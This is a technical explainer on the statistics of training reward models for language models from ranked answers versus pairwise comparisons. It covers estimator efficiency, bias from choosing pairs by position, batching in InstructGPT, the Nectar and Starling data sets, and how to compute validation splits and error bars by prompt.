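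Han and Xu tested their version of the correction on simulated data with 1,000 items and about 39,800 rankings of five items each. The 95% confidence intervals for the all-pairs estimates contained the true value 94.9% of the time. In another simulation, they added many rankings of items from one small group, and the intervals became much less reliable. The correction is therefore less trustworthy when the rankings are spread very unevenly across items.

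Computing the standard errors took 7 seconds for all pairs and 143 seconds for the full likelihood. Han and Xu's formula for the full likelihood averages over every possible order, which is impractical for long rankings. They used only the all-pairs estimator when they analysed 6,328 Hong Kong horse races with up to 14 runners. But a developer can avoid this averaging by taking the curvature of the full likelihood at the observed rankings, as in the 15-ranking example, so computing time is a weak reason to avoid the full likelihood for complete rankings.

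### What the all-pairs estimator costs in precision

The loss of precision has a simple formula if the K answers are equally good. For one ranking, an answer's entry in J is (K−1)/4, the variance its number of wins would have if the pairs were independent. Its entry in M is the actual variance, which is (K+1)/3 times as large, as derived earlier.

By symmetry, all the other entries in a row are equal, and the row adds up to zero because only differences between scores matter. Applied to differences between scores, such a matrix acts as a single number, the diagonal entry times K/(K−1). This makes J equal to K/4 and M equal to K(K+1)/12. The information per ranking is the inverse of the sandwich variance:

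J²/M = (K/4)² ÷ (K(K+1)/12) = 3K / (4(K+1))

For the full likelihood, the information about all K scores in one ranking adds up to K − H_K, half the number of separate comparisons that the ranking is worth. Each answer's share is (K − H_K)/K, and the same factor of K/(K−1) turns it into

(K − H_K) / (K−1)

After n rankings, the error variance of the estimated quality gap between two answers is 2/(nI), where I is the information per ranking. The efficiency of the all-pairs estimator is its information divided by that of the full likelihood.

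| Answers ranked (K) | Information the usual all-pairs formula reports, K/4 | True information, all pairs | Information, full likelihood | Efficiency of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.583 | 96% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 94% |
| 7 | 1.75 | 0.656 | 0.735 | 89% |
| 9 | 2.25 | 0.675 | 0.771 | 88% |

As K grows, the efficiency falls slowly towards 75%, and it is still 78% when each ranking contains 100 answers. With nine answers per ranking, a developer who uses all pairs needs about 114 rankings to match the precision that the full likelihood gives with 100. This loss is modest compared with the error in the usual formula, which gives more than three times the true information.

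For rankings of five, the formulas give the all-pairs estimator an efficiency of 92% relative to the full likelihood, and Han and Xu's simulations agree closely. Their average standard errors were 0.130 for all pairs and 0.124 for the full likelihood, which implies 91%. The all-pairs estimator can still be closer to the truth by chance. In another of their simulations, it had the smaller maximum error in about one run in five.

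The loss comes from giving too much weight to the early picks. The first pick from nine answers produces eight pairs and the last produces one, but the first holds less than twice as much information as the last. This assumes the Plackett–Luce model. Under Thurstone's Case 5, by contrast, the all-pairs estimator extracts about 99% of the information in a ranking of nine similar answers.

### Choosing pairs by their position in the ranking

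Keeping only some of the pairs, to save computing time or because certain pairs seem more reliable, can bias the result. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, worked out which selections give consistent estimates for full rankings that follow the Plackett–Luce model. Their estimator matches the model's pairwise probabilities to the observed frequencies, and it ran much faster than the standard algorithm for the full likelihood. They proved that the estimator is consistent when it uses all the pairs, but not when it uses only neighbours, such as first against second and second against third.

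The size of the bias is easy to calculate for three answers. If the true strengths of X, Y and Z are 4, 2 and 1, an unlimited number of rankings would lead to these estimates:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Estimated strengths of X, Y, Z | Implied chance that X beats Z |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4, 2, 1 | 80% |
| First place against each of the others | 4, 2, 1 | 80% |
| Neighbours only | 2.9, 1.8, 1 | 74% |
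| Each of the others against last place | 5.8, 2.1, 1 | 85% |
| First place against last place | 8, 2.4, 1 | 89% |

Keeping only neighbouring pairs biases the estimates because it drops the pair of X and Z whenever Y ranks between them. That happens in 48% of the rankings in which X beats Z but in only 24% of those in which Z beats X, so X's wins over Z are underrepresented. Keeping only the pair of best and worst answers exaggerates the gaps in quality, because it counts a win only when the winner ranks first and the loser ranks last.

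Using only the pairs that compare the first-place answer with each of the others gives consistent estimates because, under Luce's axiom, the odds of picking X over Z stay at 4 to 1 at every step where both are available. Zhao and Xia prove that selecting pairs by their positions in the ranking is consistent under Plackett–Luce only if, at each step, the pairs between the picked answer and all those below it have equal weight. That weight can differ from step to step and can be zero.

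UltraFeedback's method pairs the top answer with one of the lower answers, chosen at random with equal probability. This passes the test if the order of the dataset's ratings behaves like a Plackett–Luce ranking. However, a single pair keeps only about a quarter of the evidence in a ranking of four similar answers.

Selection by position can also happen before the developer sees the data. Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, model incomplete rankings as full rankings from which a random subset of the ranks remains. If every pair of ranks is equally likely to remain, the observed pairs are a fair sample of all the pairs implied by the full rankings. If only the top and bottom ranks remain, the developer has the data in the last row of the table and may not know that they are biased.

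### Partial rankings and Khetan and Oh's weights

Labellers often give less than a full order. If they only flag the worst of three answers, each report implies two pairs, because both of the other answers beat the flagged one. These are exactly the "each of the others against last place" pairs, so using all of them would exaggerate the gaps in quality even with unlimited data. But using every implied pair is safe when labellers give full rankings.

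Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, studied how to break partial rankings into pairs without this bias. Their method keeps only the pairs between a separator and the answers below it. A separator is an answer that splits all the others into a group above and a group below, with at least one answer below. In one of their examples, a labeller puts A first, E fifth and F last, and says that B is better than C but does not place D relative to either. This partial ranking implies 13 pairs. A and E are separators, so the method keeps A's five wins and E's win over F, and discards the other seven pairs.

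Each separator's pairs have a weight of 1/(K−p), where p is the separator's position. A separator with eight answers below it has eight pairs with a weight of 1/8 each, so every pick has the same total weight. Adapting the formula for equally good answers to these weights gives an efficiency of 97% or 98% for full rankings of three to nine answers, compared with 88% to 96% for equal weights. Dividing by the number of answers available at that pick, K−p+1, would give exactly the precision of the full likelihood when the answers are equally good.

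Khetan and Oh ran most of their simulations with 1,024 items and lists of 128, far longer than a labeller could rank. When judges ranked only their top few choices, the weighted estimator was as accurate as the full-likelihood estimator and more accurate than one with equal weights. In another simulation, where each list had eight separators at random positions, the weighted estimator's error kept shrinking as the data grew. An estimator that gave equal weight to the same number of randomly chosen pairs was inconsistent. But with small samples, the inconsistent estimator could have a smaller error because its estimates varied less.

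Khetan and Oh's most relevant result for reward models comes from a simulation that mixed rankings of different lengths. In it, 1,024 judges each ranked their top eight items out of 128, and 81,920 judges each made one pairwise choice. Weighting all pairs equally made the mean squared error about ten times as large as with Khetan and Oh's weights. The long lists produced about a million implied pairs, which outweighed the separate comparisons even though the lists held much less evidence. A developer who pools rankings of nine with ordinary pairwise choices faces a milder form of the same problem.

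The case for the weights is weaker on real data. Khetan and Oh used rankings of ten types of sushi by 5,000 people, and their estimator came closer to the "true" strengths than Azari Soufiani and colleagues' did. But those true strengths were the full-likelihood estimates from the same data, which favours methods that resemble the full likelihood. When they measured how well each estimated order agreed with the people's own rankings, the correlation was 0.309 for both the full likelihood and the weighted pairs, and 0.315 for the Borda count, which sorts the items by average rank. The all-pairs estimator would have produced the same order as the Borda count.

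The main reason to break partial rankings into smaller comparisons is computing time. The exact probability of a partial ranking is the sum of the probabilities of all the full orders that agree with it, and for long lists this sum has an enormous number of terms. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) proposes a compromise that keeps some choices among larger groups, since splitting everything into pairs can lose a lot of accuracy. Reward-model data rarely need this compromise because the lists are short. When only the worst of three answers is marked, the exact sum has two terms, and for nine answers it has at most 362,880.

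### Pairs with no answer in common

A developer who wants to keep the ordinary standard errors can choose pairs that share no answers, such as A–B and C–D from a ranking of four. The two results are independent if each answer's perceived quality fluctuates independently, as in the Plackett–Luce model and Thurstone's Case 5. The developer must choose the pairs before looking at the order, because pairing first with second and third with fourth would again select pairs by position and bias the estimates.

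Using only disjoint pairs discards much of the evidence. A ranking of nine similar answers provides only four such pairs, so about two thirds of its evidence is lost. In the 15-ranking example, the developer could keep one pair from each ranking, with five labellers assigned to each of the three pairs in advance. The standard error of the X–Z gap would then be about 0.86, compared with 0.59 for all the pairs with the sandwich correction. Disjoint pairs are useful as a quick check on a reported standard error, but using them to produce the estimates wastes evidence. They also don't remove dependence from a shared labeller or prompt.

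### When judges do not follow the Plackett–Luce model

The full likelihood is most precise only if the model of the whole ranking is correct. The all-pairs estimator relies on a weaker assumption, that the pairwise probabilities are correct.

*Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) extended the analysis of rank breaking to other models, including Thurstone's. Zhao and Xia then proved that for Thurstone's model with normal distributions, rank breaking is consistent only if every pair gets the same weight. Khetan and Oh's weights and using only the pairs that include first place both give biased estimates for that model.

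The bias can be noticeable in long rankings. In the earlier example, answer A beats each of eight equal rivals 75% of the time. Under Case 5, A comes first in 35% of rankings and each rival in about 8%. An analyst who keeps only the pairs that involve the top answer would conclude that A beats a rival 81% of the time, while the all-pairs estimator would give 75%.

The methods also give different estimates when two answers are near-duplicates. Suppose judges are evenly split between X and Y, and the third answer is a copy of Y that is always ranked next to it. X then comes first in half the rankings, and Y and its copy in a quarter each. Comparing only first place against the rest gives X a 67% chance of beating Y. The full likelihood gives 44%, which is too low, because X also comes last in half the rankings. The all-pairs estimator gives the correct 50%.

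Several answers from one language model are often similar, which seems a good reason to prefer all pairs to the full likelihood for complete rankings, with sandwich standard errors. The full likelihood could give about 14% more information at K = 9 and less for shorter rankings, but this gain depends on a model that developers seldom test. Treating every implied pair equally is harder to defend for partial rankings, or for data sets that mix long rankings with single comparisons.

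### What theory says about reward models

The results so far are for estimating a separate strength for each answer. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies a setting closer to a reward model. It assumes that an answer's score is a weighted sum of d known features, with weights θ to be learned, and that labellers rank K answers to each of n prompts according to the Plackett–Luce model.

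One of their theorems covers the full likelihood, and another covers the all-pairs estimator that InstructGPT used. If the answers vary in every feature, so that a technical term drops out, each theorem guarantees with probability at least 1−δ that the error is no larger than a certain bound:

Full likelihood: ‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ ≤ C √( K⁴ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) )

All pairs: ‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) )

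The left-hand side measures the error in the estimated weights θ̂ by its effect on the score gap between typical pairs of answers. C is an unspecified constant, and γ depends on how far apart scores can be, with a different formula in each theorem. Both estimators converge on the true weights, and the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of prompts, so quadrupling the prompts halves the bound.

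If the Plackett–Luce model holds, the full likelihood is more precise in large samples than the estimator that uses all pairs, even though its error bound is worse. Zhu and colleagues derive the large-sample variance of both estimators, and the variance for all pairs, which has the sandwich form, is larger. The bounds are only upper limits, so a higher bound does not imply a larger error. The bound for the full likelihood includes a factor of K⁴, whose square root is 81 at K = 9, but Zhu and colleagues think this factor probably comes from loose analysis.

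The bounds also don't show how much longer rankings help. The all-pairs bound doesn't depend on K, so it is the same for a ranking of nine answers as for a single pair. When the answers are similar, the derivation in this section also applies to a score built from fixed features. It implies that the error variance is about 11 times smaller with nine answers per prompt than with two, and that the all-pairs estimator is again 88% efficient.

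Zhu and colleagues also compared the estimators in simulations with three features, four or nine answers per prompt and between 10 and 500 rankings. Both estimators' errors shrank as the number of rankings grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error in the larger samples, and its advantage was greater with nine answers than with four, as the efficiency formula predicts. However, the simulated labellers followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly, which InstructGPT's labellers may not have done, and the features were fixed, whereas InstructGPT's reward model learned its own during training.

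## Training reward models on rankings

Developers who train a reward model on rankings usually use either the full Plackett–Luce likelihood or the all-pairs estimator, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A network with billions of parameters can memorise particular answers, so the way developers present the pairs to it during training also affects what it learns.

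### How InstructGPT grouped its pairs

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model on rankings of answers to 33,207 prompts. Labellers could tie answers of similar quality, and the developers dropped the tied pairs. With four to nine answers per prompt, the rankings implied between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties were dropped. If the answers to each prompt were similar in quality, the rankings carried as much information as 127,000 to 410,000 independent comparisons, according to the Plackett–Luce formula.

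The simplest way to train a reward model on rankings is to shuffle all the pairs together and go through them once. Ouyang and colleagues found that even a single pass made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted the training pairs too closely to predict new ones well.

At each training step, the optimiser adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss on a batch of examples. Each answer in a ranking of nine belongs to eight implied pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs across batches, so the network trains on the same answer in about eight separate steps during what is nominally one pass through the data. By the later steps, it can lower the loss by memorising that the answer usually wins, without learning why the answer is good. Ouyang and colleagues also found that extra passes quickly led to overfitting, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little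 difference. This fits the idea that repetition was the problem.

Their solution was to put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and divide their total loss by the number of pairs:

loss for one prompt = −(1 / (K(K−1)/2)) × Σ log P(chosen beats rejected)

The loss is summed over the pairs implied by the ranking. Each answer is used in one training step, and the network needs to process it only once because the same score is used for all its pairs.

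| One pass through the data | Ranking of 4 | Ranking of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied pairs | 6 | 36 |
| Steps that use each answer, pairs shuffled | 3 | 8 |
| Steps that use each answer, pairs grouped | 1 | 1 |
| Answers the network reads, pairs shuffled | 12 | 72 |
| Answers the network reads, pairs grouped | 4 | 9 |

Each batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs, so training took only about 520 steps. Ouyang and colleagues describe the gain in validation accuracy as large but give no figures.

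In a grouped step, the push on an answer's score is the number of comparisons it won minus the number the model predicted it would win, all divided by the number of pairs. If the model scores nine answers equally, it predicts four wins for each. The first-place answer won eight, so the push on its score is (8 − 4)/36, or about 0.11. The 36 pairs therefore affect the network only through nine win counts, which contain the same information as the ranking.

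Grouping adds no evidence, so the usual standard errors for all pairs would still be too small. It changes how often the network processes each text and, because of the division, how much weight each prompt gets.

Dividing by the number of pairs makes a ranking of nine count as much as a ranking of four. Without the division, it would count six times as much, because it has six times as many pairs. For answers of similar quality, the sandwich variance implies that the all-pairs estimator works best when the ranking of nine counts about three times as much. Dividing therefore gives long rankings too little weight, and not dividing gives them too much. Equal weights make more sense if prompts differ greatly in what makes an answer good, because a long ranking then mostly provides more detail about one unusual prompt.

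### Nectar and Starling

Developers soon built much larger collections by having a language model rank the answers, which costs far less than paying people to do it. In late 2023, Zhu, Frick and colleagues introduced Nectar, a data set of rankings made by OpenAI's GPT-4, in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*. It contains 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, or 3.8 million pairwise comparisons in total, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*.

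Nectar's advertised total of about 3.8 million comparisons counts all 21 pairs implied by each of GPT-4's 183,000 rankings of seven answers. If the answers are similar in quality, each ranking is worth 8.8 independent comparisons under the Plackett–Luce model or 7.9 under Thurstone's Case 5. Nectar would then hold the equivalent of about 1.4 to 1.6 million independent comparisons, or roughly 40% of the advertised total. This estimate is rough because the answers came from several language models of different ability, and many of them probably weren't close in quality.

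Even 1.6 million is a generous figure, because GPT-4 made every ranking. If it prefers long answers, that preference affects all 183,000 rankings, and adding prompts would measure the preference more precisely without correcting it. The developers warn in *Starling-RM-34B* that their reward model is likely to share GPT-4's preferences, including those for longer responses and certain formats.

Starling-RM-34B, a reward model with 34 billion parameters, learned from Nectar's whole rankings. Its developers used the full-likelihood estimator that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao had analysed, and two of those three also worked on Starling. This estimator's Plackett–Luce loss weights first and last place differently from InstructGPT's all-pairs loss. If a model scores seven answers equally at the start of training, the all-pairs loss pushes the top-ranked answer up exactly as hard as it pushes the bottom-ranked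 one down. The Plackett–Luce loss pushes the bottom answer down nearly twice as hard as it pushes the top one up (1.59 against 0.86), because last place is stronger evidence than first place under the Plackett–Luce model.

The Starling results don't show whether training on rankings helped. Starling-RM-34B picked the better answer 76.7% of the time on average across three benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for an earlier Starling reward model with 7 billion parameters, but the two models differ in size. The team also used the smaller reward model to train a chatbot, Starling-LM-7B-alpha, which scored 8.09 on the conversation test MT-Bench, up from 7.81 for the model they started from. GPT-4 grades that test, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4 scores highly. Finding out whether rankings or the ranking loss are responsible for an improvement requires training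 the same network in different ways on comparable data.

### Experiments that compare rankings with pairs

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) ran such a comparison with a simulated robot arm that tried to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. At regular intervals, a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compared still images from the arm's attempts and judged which showed more progress. A reward model learned from these judgements, and the arm's controller then learned to earn high scores from it. Each run used 728 queries, four in each of 182 rounds.

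Some runs used queries with two images. Others used rankings of three, four or five images and trained the reward model with either the Plackett–Luce loss or the all-pairs loss. The table shows the arm's final success rate, averaged over five runs, with its standard error. The second column applies the Plackett–Luce formula to the number of queries, assuming the images in each query are equally good.

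| Feedback and loss | Equivalent independent comparisons | Drawer, % | Door, % | Button, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 728 | 89 ± 5 | 39 ± 21 | 38 ± 16 |
| Rankings of 3, Plackett–Luce | 1,700 | 74 ± 11 | 40 ± 16 | 22 ± 6 |
| Rankings of 3, all pairs | 1,700 | 83 ± 3 | 44 ± 19 | 36 ± 13 |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett–Luce | 2,800 | 86 ± 4 | 48 ± 19 | 41 ± 18 |
| Rankings of 4, all pairs | 2,800 | 84 ± 9 | 52 ± 16 | 45 ± 8 |
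| Rankings of 5, Plackett–Luce | 4,000 | 81 ± 10 | 54 ± 13 | 26 ± 6 |
| Rankings of 5, all pairs | 4,000 | 89 ± 7 | 47 ± 22 | 7 ± 4 |

Averaged over the three tasks and all ranking lengths, the Plackett–Luce loss had a success rate of 52%, the all-pairs loss 54% and separate pairs 55%. Katkuri and colleagues compared the Plackett–Luce and all-pairs losses for each task and ranking length, making nine tests. The only difference that looked significant was on the button task with rankings of five (p = 0.045), and it was no longer significant after a correction for running nine tests (p = 0.405). They still present it as a hint that the Plackett–Luce loss can help with longer rankings. That seems too hopeful, because the all-pairs loss did better, though not significantly, with rankings of five on the drawer task.

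A tie between the losses is to be expected. For rankings of three to five similar items, the full likelihood extracts only 4% to 9% more information than all pairs do, a difference too small to detect with five runs and standard errors of up to 22 percentage points.

The lack of a clear advantage over separate pairs is more surprising, because the experiment used the same number of queries for both, and a ranking of five covers two and a half times as many images as a pair and should carry about five times as much information. The vision-language model may order five similar images less accurately than it compares two, or its mistakes may have been systematic, so more judgements could not correct them. The arm closed the door every time when trained on the simulator's true reward, and 54% of the time when trained on the best learned reward.

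A smaller test on the drawer task reduced the queries to one ranking of three per round. Those 182 rankings carry about as much information as 425 comparisons, while the runs with separate pairs used 728. Success fell to 49% with the Plackett–Luce loss and 55% with the all-pairs loss, and individual runs ranged from complete failure to complete success. Because the rankings used a quarter of the queries but also carried less information, the result doesn't show which format is more efficient either.

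Earlier robotics work found more benefit from rankings. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), an algorithm learned from answers to 25 questions about a simulated car or lunar lander, each with three or five options. Learning from the full order worked significantly better than learning from the preferred option alone. Ranking three options worked as well as picking a favourite from five, although by the formulas the ranking is worth 2.3 comparisons and the favourite 1.6. The budget was again a number of questions, although ranking several options surely takes a person longer than picking one.

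Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by asking only pairwise questions. Their method inserts each new item into an ordered list by binary search, comparing it first with an item near the middle of the list and then with one in the half where it belongs. The reward model trains on all the pairs that the list implies. On their project page, *Listwise Reward Estimation*, they report that placing an item takes about two comparisons and that the reward estimates are more accurate than those from independently chosen pairs. Each reply can only be "better", "worse" or "equal", so it holds at most 1.6 bits, however many pairs the developer derives from it. The gain must therefore come from asking more useful questions. A wrong reply early in a search could put an item on the wrong side of many others.

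Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that earlier performance guarantees did not improve as rankings grew longer, and sometimes got worse. According to Katkuri and colleagues, Lee's group proved that longer rankings do help if the items are well chosen, and found that the all-pairs loss outperformed Plackett–Luce on the same rankings. The finding about the loss agrees with the case for using all pairs on complete rankings, but it doesn't show how a ranking compares with separately asked pairs at equal cost.

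*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) reports that an image generator improved more when it learned from every image made for a prompt than when it learned from pairs. But the method also used numerical scores for the images, and it trained the generator directly, without fitting a new reward model. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training a reward model on rankings.

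A decisive experiment for language models would train the same network once on rankings and once on separately asked pairs, where both sets take the same amount of time to label. The robot studies are a poor substitute because every image in the drawer task shows the same drawer, whereas a reward model for a chatbot has to score answers to questions that were not in its training data.

### More answers or more prompts

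A developer with a fixed budget can ask for long rankings on a few prompts or short ones on many. With long rankings, labellers have fewer prompts to read. This matters when a prompt includes an article to summarise, but half of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model had 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer.

The statistical case depends on how much prompts differ. Suppose the reward model is learning how much weight people give to brevity. That weight varies between prompts, because a short answer suits a factual question better than a request for a story. More answers to the same prompt give a better estimate of the weight for that prompt, but only more prompts can give a good estimate of the average. With n prompts, the error variance is roughly

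(τ² + v/E) / n

Here τ² is the variance of the true weight across prompts, v is the error variance from a single pairwise choice, and E is the number of independent comparisons that each ranking is equivalent to. The next table uses this formula to show how many pairwise choices, each on a fresh prompt, would be as useful as one ranking.

| Variation between prompts | Ranking of 4 | Ranking of 7 | Ranking of 9 |
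|---|---|---|---|
| None (τ² = 0) | 3.8 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| Small (τ² = 0.1v) | 3.0 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Moderate (τ² = 0.5v) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Large (τ² = v) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| *Answers read, relative to a pair* | *2.0* | *3.5* | *4.5* |

If labelling cost is proportional to the number of answers read, a ranking of nine is better value when prompts vary little and worse value when they vary a lot. The two options break even when τ² is about 0.18v. This rough calculation assumes that answers are similar in quality and that ranking takes no extra effort per answer, although *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that rankings are a greater burden on annotators. Nobody seems to have measured τ² for the prompts people give to chatbots. It presumably differs between features, since factual errors are bad on most prompts but the ideal length depends on the prompt.

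The closest experiment with language models is in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025). It tested whether both answers in a comparison should come from the same prompt, but didn't vary the number of answers per prompt. An existing reward model replaced the human judge, with simulated errors that were more likely when two answers were close in quality. Sun, Shen and Ton trained each new reward model on 40,000 comparisons, then had it choose the best of 500 answers to each of a set of new prompts. The original reward model scored its choices.

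Comparisons between answers to different prompts gave substantially better results than comparisons between answers to the same prompt, across two data sets and six language models. Sun and colleagues then varied how much the answers to one prompt differed. When they chose two middling answers out of ten, same-prompt comparisons often produced a reward model that was hardly any use, and comparing across prompts helped most. When they paired the best of the ten with the worst, comparing across prompts made much less difference. Randomly chosen answers to one prompt were about as close in quality as the middling pairs.

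This may seem to contradict the rule that an evenly matched pair is the most informative. That rule concerns the gap between two particular answers. A reward model has to learn the weight of a feature, and the information about it from one comparison is

p(1−p) × (difference in the feature)²

When two answers are nearly identical, p(1−p), where p is the probability that the better answer wins, is close to its maximum of 0.25, but the answers differ so little that comparing them gives almost no information about what people value. If a single feature accounts for the whole gap in quality, a pair in which the better answer wins 92% of the time gives nearly eight times as much information about that feature's weight as a pair in which it wins 62% of the time. Several similar answers from one language model may therefore be less useful for training a reward model than the number of equivalent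 comparisons suggests, whether a labeller ranks them or compares them in pairs.

Comparing answers to different prompts would be a simple remedy if people could do it. Zhu and colleagues remark that their theoretical results extend to such comparisons. But Sun and colleagues' judge was a machine that scores every answer on one scale, whereas a person asked whether an explanation of sea salt is better than a birthday poem may have no clear idea what the question means. More varied answers to each prompt would provide some of the same benefit.

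### Splits and error bars by prompt

Developers test whether a reward model generalizes by holding back some of the data and checking how often the model agrees with the judge on it. The simplest method is to hold back a random 10% of the pairs, which works for separately collected comparisons of different answers but fails badly for rankings.

Suppose a ranking of nine answers implies that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. If the A–C pair is in the validation set and the other two are in the training set, a model can get A–C right by remembering the other two. With 10% of the pairs held back at random, a model that had memorised the training pairs could deduce about 73% of the held-back ones. If it guessed the rest at random, it would score about 87%, even if it couldn't judge any new answers. Real networks don't memorise so perfectly in one pass, but a high score on such a split is still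 weak evidence of that ability.

All the answers to a prompt should therefore go on the same side of the split. One customer may also send dozens of variations on the same request. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so no customer had prompts in both the training and validation sets. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another and allowed at most 200 from any one customer. In a separate check, they held out groups of labellers. The reward model correctly predicted the held-out labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers whose data it was trained on.

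The same issue affects error bars. If a reward model gets 70% of the pairs right on a validation set of 500 prompts with nine ranked answers each, the usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of 0.34 percentage points over the 18,000 pairs. This is too small, because pairs from one ranking tend to be right or wrong together. If the model overrates one bad answer, it can get up to eight comparisons wrong at once. Even if the model's scores were unrelated to the judge's rankings, the true variance for rankings of K answers would be (2K+5)/9 times the usual figure, which is 1.4 times for four answers and 2.6 times for nine. Differences in difficulty between prompts increase the variance further.

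A developer can correct this by calculating the share of pairs the model gets right on each prompt, then dividing the standard deviation of those shares by the square root of the number of prompts. With 500 prompts and a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, the standard error is 16/√500, or 0.7 points, twice the figure calculated from the pairs. The developer can get much the same result by repeatedly drawing 500 prompts at random from the validation set, with replacement, and measuring how much the accuracy varies between draws.

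Sometimes even the prompt is too small a unit for calculating error bars. InstructGPT's validation set for the reward model had 14,399 prompts from customers, at an average of 28 prompts each, so about 500 customers supplied them. If one customer's prompts resemble each other, the error bars should be calculated by customer. Repeating the training with different random seeds, as Sun and colleagues did five times, shows how much the result varies with chance in training, but not whether it would hold for another set of prompts.

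The most sensitive way to compare two reward models on the same prompts is to subtract one model's accuracy from the other's on each prompt, then average the differences. On a benchmark of human preferences, Starling-RM-34B was right 80.7% of the time and its smaller predecessor 76.2%. The developers used at most 1,000 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of at least 1.2 points. If the errors were independent, the 4.5-point gap would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. The uncertainty is probably smaller because both models were tested on the same prompts, but calculating how much smaller requires the results for each prompt.

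## What a rating carries that a comparison does not

Comparing answers to the same prompt can establish that A is the best of four answers about why the sea is salty, but not whether A is good enough to show to a user or better than the best of four birthday poems, however many comparisons a developer collects. A rating of 6 out of 7 helps answer both questions. But ratings depend on how each person uses the scale, and people may rate answers less consistently than they compare them. Which format is better therefore depends largely on how much noisier the ratings are.

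### Distance, level and links between prompts

Ratings of 6, 5, 3 and 1 for answers A, B, C and D suggest that the gap between B and C is twice as large as the gap between A and B. A single pairwise choice shows only which answer the judge preferred, and many choices can show the size of the gap only if judges sometimes disagree.

An answer's absolute quality matters when a developer wants to discard bad answers instead of picking the best of several. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nvidia, compares reward models trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4 with models trained on pairwise choices using the Bradley–Terry loss. The predicted ratings typically stayed between 0 and 4, so a developer could discard every answer that scores below 3. The best Bradley–Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark, and a score of −5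 from that model means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

Ratings can also put responses to different prompts on a common scale. A person who cannot say whether an explanation of sea salt is better than a poem can still rate each separately. But the ratings are comparable only if people apply the same standard to both. A rater who expects little from a chatbot's poetry may give a decent poem the same 5 as an excellent explanation.

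### Which rater effects cancel

A simple model of a rating is

rating of A = m + g × (S_A + error), rounded to the nearest available mark

where S_A is A's quality, m is the rater's leniency and g is how widely the rater spreads marks. If one rater scores both A and C, m drops out of the difference. The factor g does not. One rater might give the two answers 7 and 1 where another gives them 5 and 3. Both put A first, but one reports a gap three times as large.

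| Rater effect | One rater scores both answers | Different raters score them | One rater compares them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity or leniency | Cancels | Adds error | Cancels |
| Wide or narrow use of the scale | Distorts the gap, keeps its direction | Adds error | No effect |
| Few marks, or crowding at the top | Hides small gaps | Hides small gaps | No effect |
| Stable taste, such as a liking for long answers | Remains | Remains | Remains |
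| Momentary error | Remains | Remains | Remains |

A developer can correct for differences in raters' severity by subtracting each rater's average score from that rater's scores. This works well if every rater scores many answers and the average quality of those answers is similar across raters. If one rater received the worst answers, the correction would remove a real difference in quality.

Coarse ratings keep most of the information in an exact score, as long as raters use the whole scale. If each mark covers a range twice as wide as the standard deviation of the momentary error, a rating keeps about 75% of the information. Ratings lose more when answers crowd into the top category. An answer whose typical quality lies two standard deviations inside that category receives the top mark 98% of the time, and its rating keeps only about 13% of the information. In *Peering Through Preferences*,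 Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found that people rated about 80% of an early chatbot's answers above 4 out of 7, and gave a large share of them a 7. Today's chatbots are much better, so their answers would probably crowd the top of the same scale even more.

### The break-even point

With Thurstone's Case 5, we can calculate how much noisier ratings must be before comparing is better. Suppose a judge's impression of each answer has an error variance of σ². If the judge reports both impressions as exact scores, the difference between the scores has an error variance of 2σ², so it carries 1/(2σ²) units of Fisher information about the true gap.

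If the judge names only the better answer, A wins with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and z is the true gap divided by √2σ. The information falls to

[φ(z)² / (Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)))] × 1/(2σ²)

where φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The bracket is the share of the information that survives. When the answers are equally good, φ(0)² is 1/(2π) and the denominator is 1/4, so the share is 2/π, or 64%.

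Comparisons can still carry more information than scores if people compare more accurately than they score. When two items are nearly tied, the error variance in scoring must be more than π/2 (about 1.57) times the error variance in comparing, which means a standard deviation more than about 25% larger. This threshold rises as the difference in quality between the items grows.

| Chance of each result | Share of information a choice keeps | Scoring variance ÷ comparing variance at break-even |
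|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 64% | 1.57 |
| 75:25 | 54% | 1.86 |
| 90:10 | 34% | 2.9 |
| 99:1 | 7% | 14 |

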